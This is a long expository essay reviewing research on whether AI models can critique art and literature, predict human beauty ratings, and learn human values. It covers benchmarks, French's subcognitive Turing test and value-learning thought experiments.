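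Thirteen of the 15 models wrote better critiques of Western art than of Chinese art, and the average difference was 0.39 points. The difference was 1.08 points for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, while GPT-5.2 did very slightly better on Chinese art. The gap grew when Yu and colleagues compared only landscapes, so differences in subject matter alone do not explain it. *HanMoVLM* (2026), a paper on evaluating Chinese painting, attributes weaknesses of this kind to training data from the internet, which contains far more Western material. This is plausible, but confirming it would require training similar models on different mixtures of art.

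The scores depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Yu and colleagues tested eight models as judges, GPT-4o gave an average score of 4.52 and Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 3.42. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 disagreed so much that the researchers used one judge instead of averaging two. Adjusting that judge's scores to match human ratings reduced the average error only from 0.454 to 0.446 points. Errors on single critiques partly cancel out over hundreds of them, but a general preference for critiques of Western art would not. Yu and colleagues tried to rule out such a preference by removing the label that gave each work's culture. The gap widened slightly, but a judge can usually infer the culture from the critique itself.

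The human experts did not agree closely either. Their agreement was 0.43 overall, and only 0.35 on cultural fit, depth and accuracy, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts disagree this much about how good an interpretation is, a model cannot match all of them, and small differences between models mean little.

### Chinese art in the Palace Museum

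*CARTBENCH* (2026) covers a single tradition in more detail, using works from the Palace Museum in Beijing. It tests models from the Qwen and GLM families, along with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but none of the largest GPT or Gemini models.

The paper's main test has 14,421 questions about 1,589 works. GPT-5.2 wrote them from the museum's catalogue, and an art expert who checked 1,000 found one error. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 84% correctly. It scored between 81% and 94% on five of the six question types but 56% on the other. GPT-5 mini scored 79% overall and 46% on that same type. The paper describes this type as inferring a work's period from its style, but the order in which it lists the types suggests that the questions are about iconography, and either task requires more than describing what is visible.

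In a second test, models wrote essays on 86 works, and software measured how closely each essay matched an expert's. Human writers averaged 0.698 and the best model 0.261. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because shared phrasing raises the score. The human essays shared so many exact character sequences with the expert's that the writers may all have relied on the same standard accounts. On a looser comparison of meaning, the human essays scored 0.98 and the better models about 0.89. Three art specialists also rated essays by three of the models, but they compared the models only with one another, not with human writers.

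Models also had to propose new interpretations of 25 famous works. The specialists first rejected any interpretation that contained a serious misreading or an invented fact. Qwen3-VL-235B passed 88% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%. The most common faults were naming the wrong dynasty and misreading what the picture showed. The specialists gave the accepted interpretations average scores between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5 on the main criteria, where 3 meant competent and 4 meant distinctive and well supported.

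The last test consisted of ten pairs of paintings, each with an original and a similar-looking imitation. No model identified more than six originals, and most identified four or five. Ten pairs are too few to measure any one model's ability. Someone guessing at random would get six or more right 38% of the time, and a model that was right about 80% of such pairs would still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. But if several models were good at the task, at least one would probably have scored higher. According to an expert's analysis, the models relied too much on seals, inscriptions and fine detail, and too little on whether the brushwork was consistent across the whole painting. They also had to judge from images alone, whereas a museum would normally investigate a painting's provenance as well.

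### The features models use to recognise style

A model can give the right answer for reasons that no expert would accept. In *Curating art exhibitions using machine learning*, Covas (2025) trained models on 236 exhibitions at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Given an exhibition's title and description, the models chose suitable works far better than chance. But a model could do this by learning that exhibitions about Renaissance Spain tend to include glazed earthenware, without learning why a curator found one jug more interesting than another. Its success at predicting the choice therefore reveals little about whether it could explain it.

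In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) investigated what models rely on when they identify a style. They cut each painting and photograph of a building into 16 patches and asked a model to name the style of each patch. They recorded the model's internal numbers as it answered and used software to find recurring patterns in them. Each pattern, which they call a concept, corresponds to a set of similar patches, such as engravings with dense cross-hatching or scenes of trees and forests.

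Six art historians examined 128 concepts and judged 93 of them at least moderately coherent. They then looked at 50 works, each shown with some concepts that the model associated with the style it had named and some chosen at random, without knowing which were which. They considered 53 of the model's 75 concepts relevant to the named style, but almost none of the random ones. The historians belonged to the research team, so repeating the study with outside experts would be more convincing. They also agreed only moderately about each work's style.

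To check that the model depended on these concepts, the researchers blurred the four patches most strongly associated with a style. The model's confidence in the correct style fell further than when they blurred patches at random. This nearly meets Hills's requirement that a verdict depend on the reasons for it. But the test was of classification, which is much easier than evaluation, and the researchers extracted the concepts themselves. It does not show that a model would mention the same features when asked to justify its answer.

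When the historians and the model disagreed, the model had often relied too much on what a picture showed. For example, it strongly associated trees and forests with Romanticism. Romantic painters painted many forests, but the historians did not consider a forest alone to be a sign of the style.

### Fiction and poetry

Tests of literary judgement more often require the model to rate a work's quality directly. The correct rating depends on whose judgement the model is supposed to match, because ordinary readers and experts often disagree. According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), some studies find that ordinary readers prefer AI-generated texts even to those of canonical authors, while others find that expert judges consistently prefer human writing.

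Two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, came closer than ordinary readers to expert opinion on poetry. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) used poems already grouped by quality. Non-expert judges had ranked the best group lowest and the worst group highest, while the models sorted the poems much more accurately. Compared with those judges, the models had learned more of the standards specialists use to rank poems.

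Models can still miss faults that are obvious to a specialist. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) describes poems that AI models wrote in a Tang dynasty style with strict rules about tone and rhyme. Human experts gave one model, Gemma, 4.56 for keeping to the theme but 1.72 for following the rules, and noticed English words in some of its Chinese lines. AI judges overlooked the broken rules and rated Gemma nearly as highly as Qwen, which the experts clearly preferred. Using several AI judges did not help, because they all missed the same fault.

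Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, tested which features of a text affect a model's ratings. Moëll damaged one feature at a time in five famous passages and asked DeepSeek R1 to rate each version out of 10. Simplifying the structure lowered the rating by 2.8 points, and making the author's voice generic lowered it by 2.3. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered it by only 0.4, although the reasoning the model generated before its ratings included praise for the authors' vocabulary. That reasoning was therefore a poor guide to what the ratings depended on. Removing the distinctive voice lowered Virginia Woolf's rating by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by 0.4, roughly as a critic might expect, since Orwell is known for a plain style.

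### Judging a work or repeating its reputation

A model that rates a famous passage highly may simply have recognised it, since its training text probably includes the passage and decades of praise for it. In that case, the rating would show that the model can predict what people say about the passage, but not that it can apply their standards to a new work.

Direct evidence shows that models can recognise what they are rating. Moëll had DeepSeek R1 rate 30 texts, ranging from Nobel laureates' fiction to anonymous forum posts, and read the reasoning it produced. The model identified the source of six texts, all well-known literature or journalism, before rating them. It gave the four literary passages it recognised an average of 9.5 out of 10, and gave 8 to the only one it did not recognise, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*. With a single unrecognised literary passage, the difference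 could easily be a coincidence.

Moëll argues that the damaged passages are evidence against reliance on recognition alone, since a model that relied only on a passage's fame should have rated the damaged version as highly as the original. That is reasonable, but the damage may also have made the passages harder to recognise. Recognition can cause mistakes about pictures too. The largest model that Padó and Thomas tested mistook Georges Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for *A Sunday on La Grande Jatte*, his best-known painting, and mixed the two in its description.

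Researchers can separate judgement from reputation by using works that the model has never encountered. Moëll wrote imitations of the five literary authors, using new characters and settings. Over five repetitions, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. But the imitations were probably worse than the originals, so the difference could reflect quality, fame or both. Otsuka (2025), in *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, avoided this problem by having six models rate ten original Japanese stories in translation. Some models gave almost identical ratings every time and others varied widely, but consistency does not show whether a model judged the stories well.

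*ArtSeek* (Fanelli, Vessio and Castellano, 2025) tested models on ten paintings that had a Wikipedia article and four, from a gallery in the Italian town of Bitonto, that did not. The models included GPT-5.5, which is newer than those in the other tests. Two ordinary viewers and an art historian scored each model's account of a painting's subject, figures and historical placement, out of a total of 6. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.03 on the paintings with articles and 3.50 on the others. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, averaged 3.23 and 2.50. When the researchers let the older model look up related articles and gave it the output of a program that guesses a painting's artist and style, it averaged 3.73 on the paintings with articles and 3.67 on the others.

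GPT-5.5 did reasonably well without articles about these particular paintings, so it was not just repeating such articles. Four paintings are too few to measure the drop precisely, and they may have been harder for other reasons. The raters assessed whether the model identified a painting correctly, and nobody asked it to judge the painting's quality. The older model's improvement suggests that some failures on obscure works come from missing facts, which a model can look up. But the articles could supply only general background, such as how artists usually depict a saint.

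Another approach is to keep the work the same and change who the judge is told made it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the retellings, in English translation, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured GPT-4's version.

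| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average. The models had learned a human prejudice in favour of human authors and showed it more strongly than the people in the experiment.

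If Danto and Walton are right, taking authorship into account is not always a mistake. But some of the questions in this experiment had nothing to do with the author. One exercise required a text without the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used the letter nine times. Models chose that version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labelled as written by a human. People chose it less often with the false label, 18% of the time compared with 39%, although each of these figures is based on fewer than 40 choices.

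The models' explanations also changed with the labels. In a larger experiment, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations, in which the same model discussed the same two texts with correct and then swapped labels. When a model appealed to rule-following both times, it switched to favouring the other text in 30% of cases, compared with 9% when it appealed to clarity. A model that praises a text for following a rule under one label and faults it under another is not applying the rule.

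This experiment tests the effect of human authorship more than the effect of fame. The results were similar when the labels left out Queneau's name, and even when they described the AI as "award-winning". To test reputation directly, researchers could swap the names of a famous and an obscure human writer and see whether the model's ratings followed the names or the texts.

The most demanding test would use works newer than the model's training data. Researchers would hide the authors' names, block internet searches, and compare the model's verdicts with those of experts who had also read the works without names. The model could not have read any reviews, though it might still recognise a well-known author's style. Years later, the researchers could check how well the verdicts had predicted which works entered the canon. Judging by the Music Lab results, even a perfect judge of quality would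 get some of these predictions wrong.

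## Whether human-like ratings require a human life

People make many quick judgements that they cannot explain, such as which of two names sounds nicer or how pretty a photograph is. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) argued that a machine could match such judgements only if it had experienced the world as people do. If that is right, a machine without that experience would often fail even to predict what people will say about beauty.

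### French's rating games

In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but doubted that any machine could pass if the interrogator asked what French called subcognitive questions. People's usual answers to these questions depend on unconscious associations that they build up over a lifetime. Psychologists can measure some of these associations. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster just after reading "bread" than just after reading "dog".

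Before the test, French's interrogator asks a sample of people from the human candidate's culture a list of subcognitive questions and averages their answers. She then asks both candidates the same questions. French predicted that the candidate whose answers came closer to the averages would almost certainly be the human.

One list contains invented words to be rated from 0 to 10, so a machine cannot look up the answers. People rate how plausible "Flugblogs" is as a name for a breakfast cereal, or for air-filled bags worn on the feet to walk on water. They also rate "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, and as the surname of a glamorous film star. French expected people to find "Flugblogs" an awful name for a cereal because it brings to mind "ugh", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" brings to mind "ugly", but also "snugly" and "cuddly", and anyone thinking of a teddy bear may also think of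 the Ugly Duckling. It is therefore quite a sweet name for the bear, but a bad one for the film star.

Another list uses ordinary words and asks people to rate one kind of thing as another, such as pens as weapons or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. French rated dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places. Many people remember crawling under a pile of them as children, though no definition of dry leaves mentions hiding. Radios got 3 or 4 as musical instruments, since they make sounds and John Cage once wrote a piece for performers operating them.

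French proposed the same game with lines of poetry, which people would rate for beauty. To do as well as a person, a computer would need either to have experienced life and language as people do, or to contain a theory that gave conditions met by every beautiful line and by no other line. French thought few people would seriously defend the possibility of such a theory. Isenberg's observation that no descriptive feature improves every work is a good reason to agree. French made similar arguments about jokes and advertising slogans.

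A later paper, *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000), added questions about smells, such as whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a newly mown lawn. It also argued that typed questions could reveal what kind of body a candidate has. For example, someone with eyes on his knees would have unusual associations with bicycles, long trousers and falls in the playground. French accepted that an intelligent machine could fail such a test, as could an intelligent person from another culture, and compared it to a test of flight that only seagulls can pass.

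French's argument depends on there being no other way to acquire the associations. French considered one alternative, in which programmers would ask people questions of this kind and enter the answers. But the supply of new words and pairings is practically endless, so the interrogator could always ask about one not on the programmers' list. This is a good objection to a stored list of answers, though it is much weaker against a program that learns general patterns from what people have written, since the program can apply those patterns to pairings nobody has asked about.

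### Turney's search-engine reply

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) answered some of French's questions using AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages. The method assumes that words are associated if they often appear close together. Turney had already used it to pick synonyms in a test of English as a foreign language, where it got 74% of the questions right, compared with an average of 64.5% for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

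People judge an unfamiliar name partly by its resemblance to familiar ones, so Turney searched for words that looked like "Flugly". The most general pattern the search engine allowed was "Flu" followed by up to five more letters. For the teddy bear, Turney calculated:

association = (pages with "teddy" on which a "Flu" word appears within ten words of "bear") ÷ (all pages with both "teddy" and "bear")

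Dividing by the second number keeps a role from scoring high just because people write about it a lot. Turney did the same for "actress" on pages that contained "glamorous", and for "accountant" on pages that contained "movie". The last step turned the three associations into ratings from 1 to 10:

rating = 1 + 9 × (association − lowest association) ÷ (highest association − lowest association)

| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | All pages for the role | Association | Rating |
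|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glamorous Hollywood actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.0082% | 1 |
| An accountant in a W. C. Fields film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.0184% | 2 |
| A child's teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.0827% | 10 |

For the accountant, the formula gives 1 + 9 × (0.0184 − 0.0082) ÷ (0.0827 − 0.0082), or about 2.2, which rounds to 2.

French had called the name downright awful for the actress, good for the accountant and perfectly appropriate for the bear, so the ratings are in the right order. Turney also fixed the method in advance and allowed only one attempt at each question. But the formula always gives one role a 1 and another a 10, so the only real results are the order, which a random guess would get right one time in six, and the accountant's 2, which seems low for a name French called good.

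The actress's score depends on a single page about a milk advertising campaign, where "actress" appeared near "Fluid". The bear's score is probably better evidence. Many of the 421 pages may have contained the name "Fluffy", and French thought that "Flugly" suits a bear partly because it sounds like "fluffy".

Turney's program also rated banana peels 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10 as musical instruments. For smells, it compared how often a phrase appeared near "nice" and near "bad". The ocean got 7, based on 270 "nice" pages and 107 "bad" ones. Newly cut grass got 10, based on just one page. A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both got 5 because that was the default when the search found nothing. Turney reports that colleagues found the answers human-like and that French seemed to agree.

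These answers are rough, but they undermine French's claim that a machine needs either a human life or a complete theory. Turney's program had neither and still gave some sensible answers by counting words. It depended on human experience, because people with bodies and childhoods wrote the web pages, but it did not need to have that experience itself. Turney rejects the suggestion that web access gives a computer a kind of body, and says that reading is not an adequate substitute for having one.

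Turney did not show that a machine could pass French's test. That would require a long list of questions and a proper survey, whereas Turney answered 11 questions and consulted people informally. Turney also chose the search terms and concedes that unconscious associations might have influenced the choice.

Turney's questions also included no poetry. Better evidence on poetry comes from the experiment in which Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o sorted poems by quality much more accurately than non-expert readers did. Neither model had lived a human life, and nobody had given them necessary and sufficient conditions for a good poem. But the experiment used whole poems rather than single lines, and its standard was specialist opinion, whereas French's was ordinary people's ratings.

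### Predicting average beauty ratings

Networks trained on photographs labelled "dog" or "teapot" are useful for predicting how beautiful people will find a picture, even though these labelled photographs, unlike much text, don't record how people feel about things.

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examined 180 vision networks. Of these, 72 had been trained to recognise objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and had not been trained to predict feelings. The researchers used 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes that people had rated for beauty, pleasantness, and how exciting or calming they were. They also used a smaller set of artworks, buildings, faces and landscapes rated only for beauty.

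The researchers ran each picture through a network and recorded its internal numbers. They fitted a formula to predict people's average rating from these numbers, using all the pictures except one, then applied it to the picture left out. They repeated this until they had a prediction for every picture.

No prediction can match people's average ratings perfectly, because the averages would change slightly with a different group of people. To estimate this limit, the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two halves and compared the halves' averages. For beauty in the larger set, the two halves correlated at 0.989 (1 would be a perfect match). The object-recognition networks' predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.746 on average. Dividing the square of 0.746 by the square of 0.989 gives 0.57, so the typical network explained about 57% of the variation that any method could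 explain. Across all kinds of rating and both sets of pictures, the figure was about 54%, and the best purely visual network reached 73%.

Given these predictions, French's interrogator would usually mistake the machine for the human, because she assumes that the human will be the candidate closer to the average. For beauty in the larger set, the typical network's predictions were closer to the group's average than 74% of people's ratings were. In the smaller set, they were closer than everyone's. The fitted formula lacks the odd tastes that move real people's ratings away from the average. Pleasantness was an exception, with the typical network closer to the average than only 17% of people.

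French could reply that the formula depends on human ratings, and that the network alone does not rank pictures by beauty. Both points are true, and the formula is not a general sense of beauty either. A formula fitted to faces barely predicted the beauty of the pictures in the other collection (average correlation 0.055). Formulas fitted to landscapes in one collection worked moderately well on landscapes in the other (correlations of about 0.45). Still, the researchers did not have to enter an answer for every picture, as French's imagined programmers would, because the ratings of 899 pictures were enough to make a good prediction about the 900th.

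A very limited kind of experience also mattered. Every object-recognition network predicted people's ratings better than an untrained version of the same network. Networks trained on unlabelled images did about as well as those trained on labelled ones. The best predictions came from the networks' last layers, which usually represent objects and scenes rather than edges and patches of colour. Conwell and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend on what a network has learned from many earlier images. French was right that judging a new thing draws on past experience, but exposure to about a million pictures was enough to predict much of the variation in these ratings.

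*Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* reports that the number of a network's units that responded to a picture was related to how beautiful people found it. For faces and figurative paintings, this number seemed to explain more of the variation in beauty ratings than the features to which the units responded. But fewer active units went with higher ratings in some layers and lower ratings in others, so the result does not support a simple rule that people find things beautiful when they are easy to process.

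Networks that had also learned from language did better still. The best version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, explained 87% of the explainable variation. This does not prove that language made the difference, because CLIP also learned from far more images (400 million) than the networks trained on ImageNet. Some of the captions probably included phrases like "a beautiful sunset", which would give the network a direct record of people's feelings. When Conwell and colleagues compared networks trained on the same images, training with language gave a small advantage at two network sizes and none at a third.

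### Shared and private taste

An average rating is a poor guide to individual judgements when people disagree, as readers did about which stories were kitschy. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* distinguishes shared taste, which people have in common, from private taste, which comes from their individual histories.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared faces, landscapes, buildings and artworks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated how pleasing each picture was in one task and pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen in the other. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about buildings or art. When they rated the same pictures again, they were about equally consistent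 in every category, so their disagreement about art was not just due to more careless answers.

The lead researcher, Edward Vessel, suggests that different people value similar features in faces and landscapes because these judgements affect their daily decisions more. This is plausible for faces, but people also choose which buildings to live and work in, so this explanation accounts less well for the disagreement about architecture.

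The vision networks had the same difficulty with art. In the smaller set of pictures, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings of faces and 0.45 with people's ratings of artworks. On average, one person's ratings of artworks had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the mean ratings of everyone else, so there was less agreement for a network to predict.

On art, CLIP explained 92% of the explainable variation, against 62% for the best purely visual network trained on ImageNet. The margins of error were very wide, from 64% to 120% for CLIP and from 25% to 98% for the other network, so CLIP's advantage could be much smaller than it appears.

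Knowledge of art does not seem to remove the disagreement. *Warm, lively, rough?* asked people to rate reproductions of artworks on terms common in writing about art. Participants agreed on whether a whole work was warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light, but not on most other terms. Those who knew more about art agreed with each other no more than those who knew less. This is a problem for Hume's view that practised judges converge, although he expected them to agree on how good a work was, not on how it struck them.

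Some evidence supports French's view that taste comes from living. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* investigated how close each person's taste is to the average. For abstract images, these differences between people appeared to come entirely from their environments. If people's lives shape their taste in art so strongly, predicting an individual's taste should be a harder test for a machine than predicting the average.

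### Predicting one person's taste

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tried to predict the taste of 30 people in their twenties. Each person rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model also interviewed them in Japanese about what they liked, including what kinds of stories appealed to them in pictures and whether a picture had ever given them goosebumps.

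The researchers adjusted a vision network to fit each person's ratings. A language model then read the interview, looked for patterns in the prediction errors, and proposed features of the photographs that might matter to that person. A final program combined these features with the network's prediction. The researchers tested the complete system on 45 photographs per person that were not in the training data.

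The participants also tried to predict one another's ratings. Each participant studied five others, with access to a summary of each person's interview and that person's other 255 ratings. They then guessed how each person had rated the 45 test photographs. These guesses were the least accurate of all the predictions, and the AI system's were the most accurate, with an average error of about 0.55 points. The system's predictions were even closer to people's original ratings than the ratings those people gave the same photographs more than two weeks later.

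Changes in mood could explain that last result. Suppose someone's settled opinion of a photograph is 3.5, but her mood moves her rating up or down by half a point. She might give it 4 today and 3 in two weeks, a difference of one point. A system that predicted 3.5 would be off by only half a point both times. By averaging out her moods, it can come closer to her first rating than her second rating does, without knowing her taste better than she does.

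When participants guessed another person's ratings, every participant's errors leaned on average towards their own ratings. Someone who loved a photograph, for example, tended to overestimate how much the other person liked it. French treated a human life as a source of the associations needed to match other people's answers, but a human life also gives people their own tastes, which can bias their predictions of what others like.

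The study does not show that AI predicts taste better than people do in general. The human guessers had to learn a stranger's taste from hundreds of numbers, and a close friend might have done better. The participants were all young and mostly men, and they rated photographs rather than art. The interviews also added little overall. The complete system's average error was only 2.3% lower than that of the vision network alone. The advantage averaged 21% for photographs that people gave the top rating, but there were only 59 of those ratings.

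### Bodily sensations and awe

The vision networks and the personalised system both learned from people's ratings, but general-purpose models can rate pictures without this training. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash with those of 511 people. Each model rated the beauty of 347 photographs from 1 to 9, and each person had rated 18 of the same photographs.

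For each extra point in people's average rating of a photograph, the models' average rating rose by about 0.97 points. The models also rated photographs about 1.3 or 1.4 points higher than people did. Even so, their average was closer to the human average than a typical individual's rating was. French's interrogator could still identify them by checking whether a candidate's ratings were consistently a little too high.

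People and models also answered questions about their emotions and bodily sensations. Emotions were mostly related to beauty in similar ways for both, with more joy and satisfaction for beautiful photographs and more disgust and disappointment for ugly ones. But awe had no significant relation to beauty in people, while every model rated awe higher for more beautiful photographs. Abe and colleagues suggest that people link awe with fear and anxiety, whereas the models may have learned to connect awe with beauty from writing about aesthetics. If so, the models matched what people write about awe better than what people report when they look at photographs.

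People and models differed much more in their answers about the body. People who found a photograph beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen, and beauty had no significant relation to sensations anywhere else. Most of the models showed no link between beauty and the upper abdomen, but gave lower ratings for sensations in the hands and feet when they rated a photograph as more beautiful. People's excitement went with sensations in the lower abdomen, while the models' ratings of excitement often went with sensations throughout the body.

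Abe and colleagues think a model that learns from text may learn little about interoception, the perception of the inside of one's own body. People find these sensations hard to put into words and may use the same words for different sensations.

Other explanations are possible. People clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something, whereas the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Developers may also have trained the models to avoid answers that suggest they have bodies. Abe and colleagues cite a principle Anthropic has used in training Claude that favours the response least likely to imply that the model has a body. A model trained this way might give strange answers about its stomach even if it had learned exactly what people feel there. The researchers used the leading models of June 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

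### Which parts of a concept text conveys

Ratings of words give a better idea of what models can learn about bodies from text, because the questions are about people's experience, not the model's own. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran something close to French's rating games on a large scale. They asked four language models to rate about 4,400 words in many ways, such as how exciting "flower" is and how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso. They compared the models' answers with existing ratings from more than 4,000 people.

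The models matched people best on qualities not directly tied to the senses or movement (such as pleasantness and excitement), less well on the senses, and worst on bodily movement. The researchers checked whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agreed with each other. The models did so in 16 of 28 comparisons for the first group, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement.

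*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports how closely the models' ratings correlated with people's on individual features. For how good or bad a word's meaning is, the correlations were above 0.90 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For how much people experience something with their feet and legs, they were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

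This pattern partly supports French, because people's associations with movement seem harder to recover from text than their sense of what is pleasant. But beauty is closer to pleasantness than to the use of the feet, so the weakness may not affect beauty ratings much. In the earlier version, GPT-4 also rated how much people experience a word's meaning through sensations inside the body. Its ratings matched those of individual people about as well as people's ratings matched one another's. This makes it less likely that the models' strange answers about the abdomen came simply from a lack of information in text.

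Training on images also helps. When the models rated how much people experience things by sight, the correlation with human ratings was 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, and 0.76 for GPT-4, which was also trained on images. GPT-4 was a better model in other ways too, but it improved most on the features most closely related to vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, point out that language may contain a great deal of sensory information, which makes it hard to distinguish between learning from words and learning from the senses.

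Newer models still differ from people in how they describe abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 language models to repeat two experiments in which people list properties of a concept. Earlier work with people had found that abstract nouns bring to mind many bodily, social and emotional features. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. However, the researchers also found internal features related to bodily sensation, inner states and social life in Google's Gemma models. A model may therefore contain some of the relevant information without using it as people do when it answers.

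### Beauty ratings, greatness and enjoyment

All the studies of beauty ratings asked how beautiful or pleasing people found a picture, and most of the pictures were photographs. None of the studies asked how great a work was, which is a different question for works like *Fountain*.

People may agree more about which artworks are great than about which they like. Someone can find Picasso's portraits ugly and still call him a great painter, because she has learned about his influence from books and museums. A language model can learn the same facts from text, so it may predict judgements of greatness more easily than private taste, at least for famous works. Researchers could investigate this by asking people to rate artworks both for how much they like them and for how great they are, and then testing whether models predict which works the two ratings differ on.

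Conwell's networks had no feelings, so their success also shows that a correct rating is little evidence of enjoyment. When a chatbot gives a sunset 8 out of 10, its agreement with people is no sign that it enjoyed the view. The answers about bodily sensations are not much better evidence. Developers could train a model to report a sensation in the upper abdomen whenever it rates a photograph as beautiful. The model would then match people better, but this would be no new reason to think it felt anything.

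## Why the gap matters for value learning

A robot that looks after someone's belongings needs to work out which ones she would hate to lose, though it need not be fond of any of them itself. Researchers in value learning try to build AI systems that can infer what people value. But a system's model of a person can fit everything the system has observed about her without capturing why she treasures something.

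### Inferring values from behaviour

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) formalises the task by representing each of a person's values as a pair, (o, v). Here o is an outcome, such as having tuna for lunch, and v is a number for how good she would judge that outcome to be if she encountered it. Together, the pairs make up a function, V(o). A value-learning system observes her behaviour, forms an estimate of this function, V′(o), and acts to maximise V′. If V′ assigns the wrong number to an outcome, the system will wrongly pursue or neglect it.

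Many different values fit the same behaviour, which researchers call the underdetermination problem. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. One approach, Bayesian Theory of Mind, weighs each explanation by how likely it was beforehand and how likely it makes the behaviour. Suppose Ben usually leaves anchovies on his plate, so there is a 1% chance that he wants them and a 99% chance that he wants tuna, and that shoppers pick up the wrong can 2% of the time. Wanting anchovies then has a weight of 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, and wanting tuna has a weight of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, so the chance that Ben wanted tuna is about two in three.

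Learning people's values from their choices works only if the system starts with sensible assumptions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples more, or she may want exactly that sequence of purchases and nothing else. Both explanations fit her purchases perfectly. Telling the system to favour simple explanations does not solve the problem. The paper cites Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity cannot even rule out the theory that people are trying to frustrate their own wishes.

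A system that interpreted all of Ben's behaviour correctly would still face what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. People care about many outcomes they have never had a chance to react to. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom, for instance, but has never had to run from one. V′ could match V on everything a person has revealed and still be wrong about the rest. A critic faces a similar problem with a work unlike any her community has judged before.

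Statistics can sometimes fill the gap. Spotify predicts fairly well whether someone will like a band she has never heard, because it has data on many other listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for highly personal situations or for events without precedent. The problem also grows with a system's power, because a more powerful system has to be right about more than which song to play next.

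De Font-Reaulx proposes that systems infer values from other values. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps, a system can infer that she values being vaccinated, even if it has never seen her near a clinic. The value of an outcome is then:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

The first term, r(o), is the outcome's intrinsic value, and Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so the vaccination is worth 15 to her. The same reasoning applies to the scorpion, which threatens a person's health, but it helps much less with things that people treasure for their history.

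### A mother's ring

Suppose a household robot records its owner's jewellery by weight, metal and shape. One item is a plain gold band weighing four grams, which belonged to her late mother. A dealer offers to exchange it for an identical band and add a penny. The robot compares the two outcomes:

V′(swap) − V′(keep) = [value of a 4 g plain gold band + £0.01] − [value of a 4 g plain gold band] = £0.01

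The value of the band cancels out, so the robot makes the swap. A better estimate of how much the owner likes the band would not stop the robot, because even if it valued the ring at a million pounds, it would value the copy at a million pounds too.

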